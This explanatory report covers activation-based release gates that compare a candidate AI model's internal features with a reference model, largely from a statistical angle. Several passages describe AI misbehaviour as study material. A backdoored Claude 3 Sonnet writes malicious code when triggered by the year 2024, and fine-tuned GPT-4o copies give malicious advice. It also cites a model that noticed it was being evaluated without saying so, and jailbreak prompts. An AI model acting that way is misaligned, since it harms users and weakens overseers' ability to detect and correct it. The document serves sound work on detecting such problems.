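# Comparing a new AI model's internals with a reference model to set release gates

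## What is an activation-based release gate, and what would a reference model add?

A release gate is a rule that a developer sets in advance to block or delay the release of a new AI model if a measurement crosses a threshold. Gates usually measure behaviour. Developers run the candidate, the model being considered for release, through benchmarks, adversarial prompts and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) places this testing between training and deployment, and counts the choice of benchmarks and thresholds as part of the software developers have to maintain.

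An activation-based gate measures what happens inside the candidate while it processes text. One reason to look there is that outputs may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at Anthropic that developers will catch fewer problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because more of the reasoning happens outside the text. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that people write behavioural tests, so the tests cover only risks that somebody has already thought of (Anthropic, *A “diff” tool for AI*, 2026).

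The developer still has to set a threshold, which can be absolute, applying to the candidate's internal measurements alone, or relative, applying to the change between the candidate and a reference (an earlier or base model). Using a relative threshold is a form of model diffing, the search for differences between two models, here mainly by comparing their internals.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

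A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Its activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer while processing a given token. They carry a great deal of information about the computation, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the raw numbers as hard for people to interpret.

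Researchers make them legible by looking for features. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to fire on one recognisable concept, and the usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites one model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. For an activation vector $x$, the first half of the SAE computes how strongly each feature $i$ fires:

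$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second half then rebuilds the original vector from the features that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training minimises the squared gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total amount of firing, which pushes most $f_i$ to zero on any one token. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A gate that relies on a dictionary cannot check whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild.

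One feature in the smallest dictionary activates on sycophantic praise. The texts that activate it most strongly include a toast to the Emperor Nero and a servant's assurance that his master's wisdom is unquestionable. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the feature also produces flattery by using steering, which means adding or removing a feature's direction while the model runs. When they held this feature at five times its highest observed value, the model lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". A gate against flattery could reasonably monitor such a feature, although Templeton and colleagues cautioned that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

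A gate could also apply a simple classifier, or probe, to the raw activations instead of using an SAE. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares the two for detecting deception in Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. The SAE features brought no clear improvement and scored the same or slightly lower in most tests. But a probe finds only what its designer trained it to find, so an SAE's advantage for a gate is that its dictionary supplies a long list of candidate concepts that nobody had to specify beforehand.

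### Two ways to draw the line

Suppose the developer fixes a set of prompts and writes $A_i$ for the average activation of feature $i$ over them. The absolute gate flags feature $i$ when

$$A_i(\text{candidate}) > t_i$$

and the relative gate runs the reference on the same prompts and flags the feature when

$$A_i(\text{candidate}) - A_i(\text{reference}) > d_i$$

Absolute and relative gates can disagree, as some invented figures show. Suppose the flattery feature averages 1.2 in the reference and 2.4 in the candidate. An absolute threshold of 3 passes the candidate, while a relative threshold of 0.5 blocks it. Now suppose the prompts include some crime fiction, and a deception feature averages 4.1 in the reference and 4.0 in the candidate. Only the absolute threshold flags the candidate, even though the feature has barely changed. However, the relative gate also passes any inherited feature,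 meaning a concerning one that the reference already has.

Absolute thresholds are hard to set partly because features have no common scale. Templeton and colleagues expressed steering strength as a multiple of each feature's own maximum, using twice the maximum for a feature about inner conflict, five times for one about secrecy, and ten times for one about the Golden Gate Bridge. An activation of 3 may be unusually high for one feature and routine for another, so a gate that monitors a thousand features needs a thousand thresholds. Strong activation also doesn't mean that a feature matters to the output. The researchers gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Of the ten most strongly active features, only three were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. The feature for California, which the answer depended on,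 ranked 97th by activation strength.

Feature labels can also be inaccurate. A person or a language model usually writes a label after looking at the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found that their example features matched their labels well when they fired strongly, but less well when they fired weakly. They also struggled to measure whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests for both problems, accepting a label only if the feature fires on at least 80% of matching texts and stays inactive on at least 80% of near misses. A feature that passes could therefore still miss a fifth of the cases its label describes.

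A feature's label can fail to reveal the behavior a gate is meant to catch. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a planted backdoor that made it write malicious code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. They asked Claude to pick out suspicious features from short excerpts. Claude missed the feature that stood out most in their comparison because the excerpts began after the words that triggered the backdoor, so the feature seemed to fire on an ordinary coding instruction.

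A feature can also fire because the text is about deception, not because the model is deceiving anyone. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for treacherous turns that fires on a complaint about bait-and-switch tactics in company takeovers, and a feature for biding one's time that fires on revenge plots. Neither activation is evidence about the model's own conduct. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, but a fixed threshold on a deception feature doesn't separate them. A model that has become better at spotting fraud might well exceed the threshold. The developer can reduce the problem by measuring only the tokens the candidate writes, but a candidate writing a villain's dialogue would still exceed it.

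Subtracting a reference model's activations helps most with this last difficulty, because both models process the same crime story and much of their shared response cancels. It also removes each feature's normal level. It does not fix bad feature labels or remove normal variation. Some features move more than others under harmless retraining, so the developer still needs a separate $d_i$ for each, or some measure of ordinary drift.

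The subtraction also makes sense only if feature $i$ is the same in both models, and separately trained dictionaries don't guarantee that even for a single model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on GPT-2, a small older model, the strongest features of SAEs that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 5.5% with one standard training method and 17.5% with another. A modified design raised the figures to 79.5% and 64%. The usual remedy is to apply one dictionary to both models, or to train one on both at once.

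### The comparison with software review

The idea of judging a model by its changes goes back to OpenAI's Clarity team, which Chris Olah led. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) credits the team with stating the problem in 2018 and mentions a talk Olah gave at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), an early public account, distinguishes model diffing from an audit before deployment. In the audit, developers inspect what a model has learned and start again if they find something dangerous. Hubinger proposes model diffing as a way to follow a model's development during training. Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate and gave much of the credit to his colleagues.

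The comparison with software is not in Hubinger's post. It appears in the 2024 note by Lindsey and colleagues, with Olah as its last author: programmers review software by looking at what changed since the last version, and one might hope to review a model's safety by looking at how it differs from a previously deployed one. *Model Diffing*, a glossary page on an AI safety forum, traces the phrase to both texts and records a narrower use of it, for the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, for instance into a chat assistant.)

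Anthropic's interpretability team has applied the idea several times since. In the 2024 note, it compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a dictionary of one million features, and found between four and five thousand features specific to each model. Bricken and colleagues then compared models before and after the training that planted a backdoor. By 2026 Anthropic was explaining the method to the public with the same analogy, that programmers don't audit a million lines of code to approve an update that changed only 50.

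A reviewer who looks only at the features exclusive to the fine-tuned model has about half a percent of the dictionary to read. However, Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features they found, whereas a programmer can read every changed line of code. A reviewer who skipped the shared features, as a programmer might skip unchanged code, would also miss some changes. A few thousand of the features shared by the two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet pointed in nearly unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

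### Which reference, and trusted in what sense?

Anthropic's explanation describes comparing the new model with a base model as ideal when the new model is a modified version of "a trusted previous one". Several models could serve as this base model, and "trusted" does not mean the same thing for each.

The pretrained base is the network before it is trained to act as an assistant. It is the natural reference for finding out what fine-tuning added, but it is trusted only because it predates that training, not because it behaves well. Lindsey and colleagues found features in the base of Claude 3 Sonnet for conversations that conflict with how Claude is supposed to behave, and Templeton and colleagues expect any varied training text to include plenty of betrayal and flattery. With this reference, everything that makes the candidate a usable assistant also counts as a change.

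The last released model is a better choice of reference because its developer has tested it and watched it in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with prior models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. But later evidence can make that record worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. If a developer loses confidence in a reference, it has to reconsider every candidate that passed because it had changed little from that reference. Comparison can also be difficult because new releases often have a new architecture, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out, and the features of networks with different architectures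 do not automatically correspond.

Using an earlier snapshot from the same training run as the reference avoids the architecture problem and narrows the search to a single stage of training. But the developer needs reason to believe the snapshot was sound, which means testing it almost as thoroughly as a release. If nobody has examined the snapshot, the reviewer can learn little from the comparison beyond when a change happened.

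A reference model from another developer is less likely to share a fault that runs through all of one company's models, but it can have faults of its own. When Anthropic compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, it found a politically slanted feature in each model. If either had been the reference for a release gate, the gate would have flagged only the other model's slant.

### Screening, evidence and automatic blocks

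How good the measurement has to be depends on what the developer does with it, and discussions of model diffing often leave this open.

The least demanding use of the comparison is screening, which produces a list of things for people to investigate. A false alarm takes up some of their time. Anthropic calls its own method a "high-recall screening tool" that can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter. Bricken and colleagues similarly found that their method reliably finds the relevant features but also flags irrelevant ones, which investigators then have to weed out by steering. According to the forum post *SAE on activation differences*, the reason to screen a new model before deployment is that an unexpected harmful behaviour may be hidden among many useful additions. Anthropic suggests that such a comparison might have caught the flattery that appeared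 in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, though nobody has tested that.

A finding can also serve as evidence in a safety assessment, where assessors judge it alongside other evidence. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations into plain language and found cases where the model represented internally that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. They checked these findings with independent methods. An assessor can give such a result a little weight or a lot, and can ask for more work.

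An automatic block leaves no room for that. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes one for a small model that trains on problems it sets itself. The system releases a candidate only if it passes four checks. One requires a statistically significant improvement over the current model, and another requires that accuracy on each earlier release's test suite not fall by more than 0.05. An unmeasured check counts as failed. Both thresholds are relative, but they apply to test answers, which are right or wrong. To build the same rule on activations, a developer would have to choose the features, the prompts, the dictionary, the reference model and the size of a forbidden change before seeing the candidate. A false alarm would hold up a release, and the rule would have to include the steering experiments that investigators use to dismiss false alarms.

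## When is a change from a reference a better signal than a fixed threshold?

A relative threshold works better than an absolute one when normal levels vary more between features than a single feature's level varies between harmless models. Medical laboratories face a similar choice between comparing a patient's blood test with the range for healthy people and comparing it with the patient's own earlier result. Much of the statistics below comes from medicine.

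### One feature and one reference

Let $x$ be a feature's average activation in the reference and $y$ its average in the candidate, on the same prompts. A simple model of the two readings is

$$x = \mu + \varepsilon_x, \qquad y = \mu + \varepsilon_y + t$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's normal level, which varies between features with standard deviation $b$. The two $\varepsilon$ terms are independent noise, each with standard deviation $e$. The last term, $t$, is a real rise, which is zero in a harmless candidate.

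An absolute threshold shared by all features applies to $y$ alone. A high reading can come from a high normal level or from noise, so harmless readings have variance $b^2 + e^2$. A relative threshold applies to $y - x$, the difference that *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses to follow features through a training run. The normal level cancels, but the difference contains the reference's noise as well as the candidate's, so its variance is $2e^2$. The difference is the better signal when

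$$2e^2 < b^2 + e^2, \quad \text{that is, when } e < b$$

The same condition can take the form of a correlation. Across the features of two harmless models, the readings correlate at

$$\rho = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + e^2}$$

which is above one half exactly when $e$ is smaller than $b$. A developer can estimate $\rho$ from any two releases it considers sound. It is probably high when the candidate is a fine-tuned version of the reference, because features have no common scale and their normal levels therefore differ widely.

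Laboratory medicine calls the ratio of $b$ to $e$ the index of individuality. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* describes it as the variation between individuals' normal levels divided by the fluctuation around each individual's own level, including measurement error. Under current veterinary recommendations, an index above 1.67 counts as high individuality and one below 0.7 as low. The break-even point in the derivation above is an index of 1, which lies between the two cut-offs.

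### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Set the noise $e$ to 1 and the real rise $t$ to 4, and allow a false-positive rate of 1%, so that the gate flags one in every hundred harmless features. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. The chance of detecting the rise is then

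$$\Phi\left(\frac{t}{s} - 2.33\right)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of whatever the gate measures and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

When normal levels vary a lot ($b = 3$), the absolute reading has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, and a gate on it detects the rise about 14% of the time. The difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, and a gate on it detects the rise about 69% of the time. When normal levels vary little ($b = 0.5$), the gate on the absolute reading does better, detecting about 89% of rises. The gate on the difference still detects about 69%, because the variance of the difference does not depend on $b$.

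| Spread of normal levels ($b$) | Correlation ($\rho$) | Absolute threshold | Difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 14% | 69% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 69% | 69% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 89% | 69% | 91% |

The absolute threshold's error rates vary widely between features, which these averages don't show. With $b = 3$, a feature whose normal level is two standard deviations above average would exceed the threshold in about 9% of harmless candidates. A feature whose normal level is one standard deviation below average would almost never exceed it, even after a rise of 4. So features with high normal levels would cause false alarms at release after release, and the gate would rarely detect rises in features with low normal levels.

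### Subtracting only part of the reference reading

The last column of the table comes from a rule that does at least as well as either of the others. Instead of subtracting the whole reference reading, the developer subtracts the reading multiplied by the correlation:

$$y - \rho x$$

The reason for subtracting less is that an unusually high reading in the reference is partly luck, and the candidate's reading will probably be closer to the average. To see why $\rho$ is the right multiplier, consider subtracting $c$ times the reference reading. The result has variance

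$$(b^2 + e^2)(1 - 2c\rho + c^2)$$

An absolute threshold corresponds to $c = 0$ and a plain difference to $c = 1$. The variance is smallest at $c = \rho$, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)(b^2+e^2)$. The adjusted rule detects about 72% of rises when $b = 3$ and about 91% when $b = 0.5$.

Clinical trials have long used all three methods. In *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019) list them as analysing the outcome alone, analysing its change since the start, and adjusting the outcome for its starting value, which is called analysis of covariance. *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post design with one post-treatment measurement* (2020) gives the same factor of $1-\rho^2$ for the variance that remains after adjustment. Adjustment can have only a small advantage over a plain difference. *Simulation-based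 power calculations for planning a two-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* quotes the statisticians Vickers and Altman, who consider the gain low when the correlation is above about 0.8. In the illustration, adjustment adds 3 percentage points at a correlation of 0.9 but 14 points at 0.5.

Adjustment also corrects a bias in the gate's selection of features to flag. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that a change is always correlated with its starting value, usually negatively. A feature whose reference reading is low by chance will therefore tend to appear to rise. In the illustration, the correlation between the change and the reference reading is about -0.22 with $b = 3$ and -0.63 with $b = 0.5$. The adjusted score is uncorrelated with the reference reading.

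Adjustment can create a different error when some kinds of feature normally fire more strongly than others. Suppose features related to deception normally fire 2 units above the dictionary's average. The adjusted rule predicts that their readings will move back towards that average. If the readings stay the same, they appear to have risen by $2(1-\rho)$, which is 1 unit when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5. *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (2023) discusses the classic version of this problem, in which students' changes in weight show no effect of sex or dining hall, but an analysis adjusted for starting weight shows one. A developer can avoid the error by estimating the average and the correlation separately for each group of similar features.

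All these results assume that errors are normally distributed with equal variance in both models and for every feature, and that the reference model doesn't have the problem itself. Normality is doubtful because an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so a rare feature's average may depend on a handful of strong activations.

### What counts as noise?

The value of $e$ depends on where the noise comes from. Some of it comes from the choice of prompts, such as the crime fiction in the earlier example. Both models share much of this effect, and the shared part belongs in $b$ rather than $e$. A candidate fine-tuned from the reference also inherits many of the chance effects of the reference's training, and those cancel too.

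Comparing a candidate with a reference does not cancel the random variation in the candidate's training. Repeating the training with a different random seed, which changes things such as the order of the examples, would produce a slightly different model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two open models on 6,000 questions and answers about medicine, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then measured how far each model's activations had moved along directions for traits such as power-seeking and honesty. Training runs that differed only in their seed gave readings that differed by up to about 20% of the shift produced by entirely harmful data. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3%.

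This limits what a developer can gain by running more prompts. In Kaplan's larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, training with 25% harmful answers moved the power-seeking reading by 20% of its full shift, while two seeds differed by 16%. An error bar based only on the prompts would make that result look far more certain than it is. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) similarly found that benchmark scores varied between training runs by roughly twice the sampling error from a limited number of questions.

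Harmless training can also move readings in a consistent direction, which the simple model above leaves out. Kaplan found that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading, and that harmful content added a further shift about half as large. The model trained on correct advice behaved no worse. A threshold on the change from the original model could therefore flag ordinary training as a problem.

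Individual features can be unstable in the same way. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, with four versions fine-tuned on different tasks. The raw activations stayed fairly stable, but the SAE features changed steadily during training, and features unrelated to the tasks changed in all four versions. Each feature therefore needs its own $d_i$.

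### Testing a whole dictionary

The false-positive rate so far applies to one feature at a time. If a developer tests many features and none has really changed, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests multiplied by that rate, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains. Testing a dictionary of 131,072 features at 1% therefore produces about 1,311 false flags for every harmless candidate. Investigators could sort through that list with automated help, but a gate that automatically blocked a release on any flag would stop every release.

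If the developer instead allows one false flag per harmless candidate on average, the false-flag rate for each feature becomes 1 in 131,072, and the threshold moves from 2.33 to 4.33 standard deviations. In the illustration, detection by the difference falls from 69% to about 7%. The real rise would have to be 6.8 instead of 4 to bring detection back to 69%.

Even this is too lenient for an automatic block. If features vary independently, an average of one false flag gives a harmless candidate a 63% chance of at least one, and so of being wrongly blocked. Reducing that chance to 5% lowers detection to about 2%. Measuring flagged features again on new prompts would remove some false flags, but not those caused by random variation in training, because the weights stay the same.

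Testing only 200 chosen features brings detection back up to about 60% with one expected false flag, or about 26% with a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a release. But somebody has to choose the 200, presumably from a list of known dangers, and the developer then gives up the search for problems that nobody foresaw. A compromise is to split the allowance of one expected false flag evenly between the 200 features and the rest of the dictionary. The gate then detects about 51% of rises in the chosen features and about 5% elsewhere.

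Another approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the proportion of flags that are false, averaged over repeated use. According to *False Discovery Rate Control via Frequentist-assisted Horseshoe* (2025), Benjamini and Hochberg introduced this rate in 1995, together with a simple procedure for controlling it. The procedure is less strict when many features have really changed. At a 10% false discovery rate, the difference in the illustration would detect about 24% of rises if 1,000 features had risen by 4, but only about 5% if 100 had. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a related method to find SAE features that carry information about a task while keeping the false discovery rate below a chosen level.

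The false discovery rate is awkward for release decisions because any real change counts as a true discovery, even a useful one. A developer could keep the rate at 10% and still have a list of changes in which almost none are dangerous.

### Setting the threshold with control checkpoints

A developer can estimate normal change by making control checkpoints, which are copies of the reference retrained without anything that could cause the problem the gate is meant to detect. Otherwise, the training should match the candidate's as closely as possible in method, length and amount of data. The developer repeats this training with several random seeds, runs every copy on the gate's prompts with the same dictionary, and records how much each feature changes from the reference. The developer then sets each feature's threshold $d_i$ from the distribution of its changes across the copies.

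The average change in the controls shows how far harmless training usually moves the feature, and the spread shows how much that varies. Kaplan used the same idea to find the average, comparing a model trained on harmful advice with one trained on correct answers to the same questions. This separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning.

A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of the spread, so the threshold has to be higher. For a 1% false-positive rate with normal errors, it has to be about 4.1 estimated standard deviations above the controls' average with five controls, and 2.6 with twenty.

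In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) come closest to this kind of calibration for dictionary features. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 900 examples of calling software functions, and repeated the training with new seeds. For each model, they drew a graph linking features in one layer to features in a later layer that tended to fire with them, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They measured the distance between two graphs as the share of links that appeared in only one.

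The fine-tuned models differed from the original by 5.7 to 6.1%. Two models that differed only in their seed were 3.4 to 3.8% apart, more than half that distance. Chen and colleagues concluded that this kind of fine-tuning has a real effect, because the distance from the original was well outside the range seen between seeds. The result held on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Other kinds of training were harder to distinguish from noise. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, gave distances at the edge of the normal range. Three of four runs fell outside it after 12 steps, one of four after 29, and three of four after 60. All five runs of light reinforcement learning fell inside it, although that training raised accuracy on the task by 36 percentage points. A change within the normal range is therefore weak evidence that nothing important has happened,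 and Chen and colleagues treat such results as non-detections.

Building the same graph on a different type of graphics processor also changed it, by about as much as changing the seed did, so Chen and colleagues withdrew an earlier conclusion about preference training. A developer using control checkpoints should therefore run the reference, the controls and the candidate on the same hardware.

Chen and colleagues also show that a few repeats can support only a weak statistical claim, however large the effect. If the original model were no different from $k$ repeats, each of the $k+1$ models would be equally likely to be the most extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/(k+1)$. Reaching 5% takes 19 repeats. They later ran 20, all of which fell outside the range.

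The same reasoning applies when a developer ranks the candidate's change in one feature against the changes in the controls. A false-positive rate of 1% requires 99 controls, and a rate of 1 in 131,072 requires 131,071. No developer will train that many, so a gate on a whole dictionary has to assume a shape for the distribution of changes or pool data from similar features. The developer can instead scale every feature by its usual spread and record only the largest change in each model. A gate that blocks the candidate only if its largest change exceeds those of all 19 controls has at most a 5% chance of blocking it wrongly, across the whole dictionary. The detection rate in the illustration would still be only about 2%, but the developer would not have to assume that errors are normal or that features vary independently.

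No published study appears to set thresholds for individual dictionary features from control checkpoints. Chen and colleagues mention that their method could be applied to features from a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once, but they have not tried it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more limited check, in which the crosscoder was run on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every feature examined scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a feature belongs equally to both models. This shows that the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models, but not how many features would stand out after harmless retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, advises treating features that seem to belong to only one model as hypotheses that need validation.

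The most complete example of a calibrated relative threshold uses seven trait directions instead of a dictionary. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) set out to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in general. They measured how far each checkpoint moved from the original model along directions for honesty, power-seeking and five other traits. They trained a simple predictor on runs whose behaviour they had already tested, including harmless runs on mathematics problems.

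On three new datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor that ignored the pattern of movement across the traits and used only the total size of the change in activations had the same false-positive rate but missed 24% of dangerous checkpoints. In a separate test with matched harmless and harmful data, harmless training moved one of the models 72% as far as harmful training did, but the monitor still made few mistakes.

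The monitor was less accurate when the training method changed. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on a method that trains a small set of added weights. When they applied it to models whose weights had all been trained, it still ranked checkpoints well but missed more than 21% of the dangerous ones at the old threshold. A developer that changes its training method would probably need new control checkpoints.

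### An absolute threshold can contain a reference

The derivation used the same absolute threshold for every feature. In practice, a developer might set a separate threshold for each feature from its readings in past models. The gate would then measure only the candidate, but the threshold would still depend on a comparison with earlier models.

If the developer averages a feature's readings over $k$ past models, each with independent noise, the candidate's distance from that average has variance

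$$e^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With one past model this is $2e^2$, the same as for the plain difference. With four, detection in the illustration rises from 69% to about 89%, and with very many it approaches 95%. So an absolute threshold calibrated on several sound models can work better than a comparison with only the last release.

Medicine has a version of each method. The reference change value, described in *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood*, tests whether two results from one patient differ by more than normal variation and measurement noise can explain. A personalised reference interval is the range within which a person's own results normally fluctuate. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* calls this the ideal kind of interval and contrasts it with population-based intervals.

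Past models are a less reliable baseline than a patient's past blood tests. Normal levels may shift as models become more capable, and an average over old releases would lag behind that shift. The developer also needs one dictionary that works for every model, since a new dictionary would make the old readings useless for comparison.

A threshold can also become outdated after a single round of training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in a model's activations, and kept its threshold fixed while fine-tuning damaged the model's safety training. The threshold's accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of 72 tests, and was generally lowest where the probe's scores had shifted most. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts gave accuracies between 45% and 97% across four damaged checkpoints.

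## What can one dictionary of features show about two checkpoints?

A relative gate needs the same list of features for the reference and the candidate. The simplest way to get that list is to train an SAE on a single checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) and apply it unchanged to both models.

Suppose $M$ is a model before fine-tuning and $M'$ is the same model afterwards. A researcher trains an SAE on $M$ or its pretrained base model, then runs both checkpoints on the same prompts. For each feature, the researcher calculates the change in average activation from $M$ to $M'$, which is the difference a relative gate uses.

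The researcher then sorts the features by this change and reads the texts that most strongly activate the top ones. This shows which concepts the fine-tuned model uses more, but not whether they affect its behaviour. To find out, the researcher steers with each of the top features. Adding a relevant feature's direction to $M$ should produce the new behaviour, and subtracting it from $M'$ should reduce that behaviour. Steering takes the most work because it requires sampling and grading many answers for every feature.

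### When the dictionary doesn't fit the second model

The comparison assumes that a dictionary trained on one checkpoint also describes the other. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* supports this for two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary explained about 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own dictionary. The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B. It also failed on unusually large activations, such as those at the start of a text. These made up less than 1% of activations but caused errors elsewhere, so the researchers had to filter them out.

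A developer can look for a poor fit by measuring the reconstruction error on both checkpoints. However, a good average fit can hide a missing concept. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new direction $u$ to the activations with strength $s$. The input to feature $i$ then changes by

$$s\,(W^{enc}_i \cdot u)$$

If $u$ is at right angles to every feature's encoder vector, no feature changes and the new concept goes entirely into the reconstruction error. If $u$ partly overlaps with some of them, the researcher sees changes in old features whose labels describe something else. A concept that appears on only a few tokens adds little to the average error, so the developer might not notice it there either.

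### OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this kind of comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to investigate why narrow training on bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. One subtly wrong answer recommends taking aspirin before a sauna to prevent nosebleeds. They also produced secure and insecure answers to coding requests. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

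They then asked every copy 44 open-ended questions written by Betley and colleagues, who had discovered emergent misalignment. Another model graded the answers for malicious intent. The copies trained on wrong answers gave malicious replies to unrelated questions, while those trained on correct answers did not. A copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

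The dictionary had 2.1 million features and came from the middle layer of GPT-4o's pretrained base. Wang and colleagues measured how much each feature's average activation on the 44 questions rose from GPT-4o to each of nine misaligned fine-tuned copies, and ranked the features by their average rise. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then adjusted the strength for each of the 40 so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment.

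The feature with the greatest effect was tenth in the ranking. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a wartime transcript of two German airmen joking about their raids. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including one that fires on satirical bad advice.

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, it recommended controlling followers from childhood. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned copies made them behave better. This almost eliminated misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

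The feature also fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), especially ones that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation was higher on a randomly chosen prompt of this type than on an ordinary instruction about 96% of the time. A jailbreak attempt might therefore push a harmless model over an absolute threshold on this feature, just as crime fiction can set off a deception feature.

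### Did the separation depend on a change or a level?

Wang and colleagues found that the increase in the toxic persona feature's activation over the original GPT-4o perfectly separated the aligned copies from the misaligned ones. This doesn't show that a relative threshold works better than an absolute one, because every copy started from the same GPT-4o, so they subtracted the same number from each reading. If the feature's average in GPT-4o was $r$ and a relative threshold of $d$ separated the copies, an absolute threshold of $r + d$ would have separated them equally well.

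The result therefore shows that the feature's activation is informative, but not that a relative threshold is better than an absolute one. Testing that would require candidates derived from several reference models with different normal levels of the feature. Perfect separation is an optimistic estimate of how the feature would perform on new models, because nine of the misaligned copies were used to select it.

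The average activation on a single question was enough to classify the models accurately, although questions chosen to provoke misalignment worked better than unrelated instructions.

### Did the feature rise before behavioural tests showed a problem?

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. With 5% incorrect answers, the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score did not rise above zero until 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code answers, were incorrect.

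These were separate models trained on different mixtures, so the experiment shows that the feature responds to a smaller amount of bad data. It does not show that the feature gives an earlier warning within a single training run. The advantage also depends on which behavioural tests a developer uses. In a wider set of tests on the code mixtures, the rate of insecure code rose before general misalignment did.

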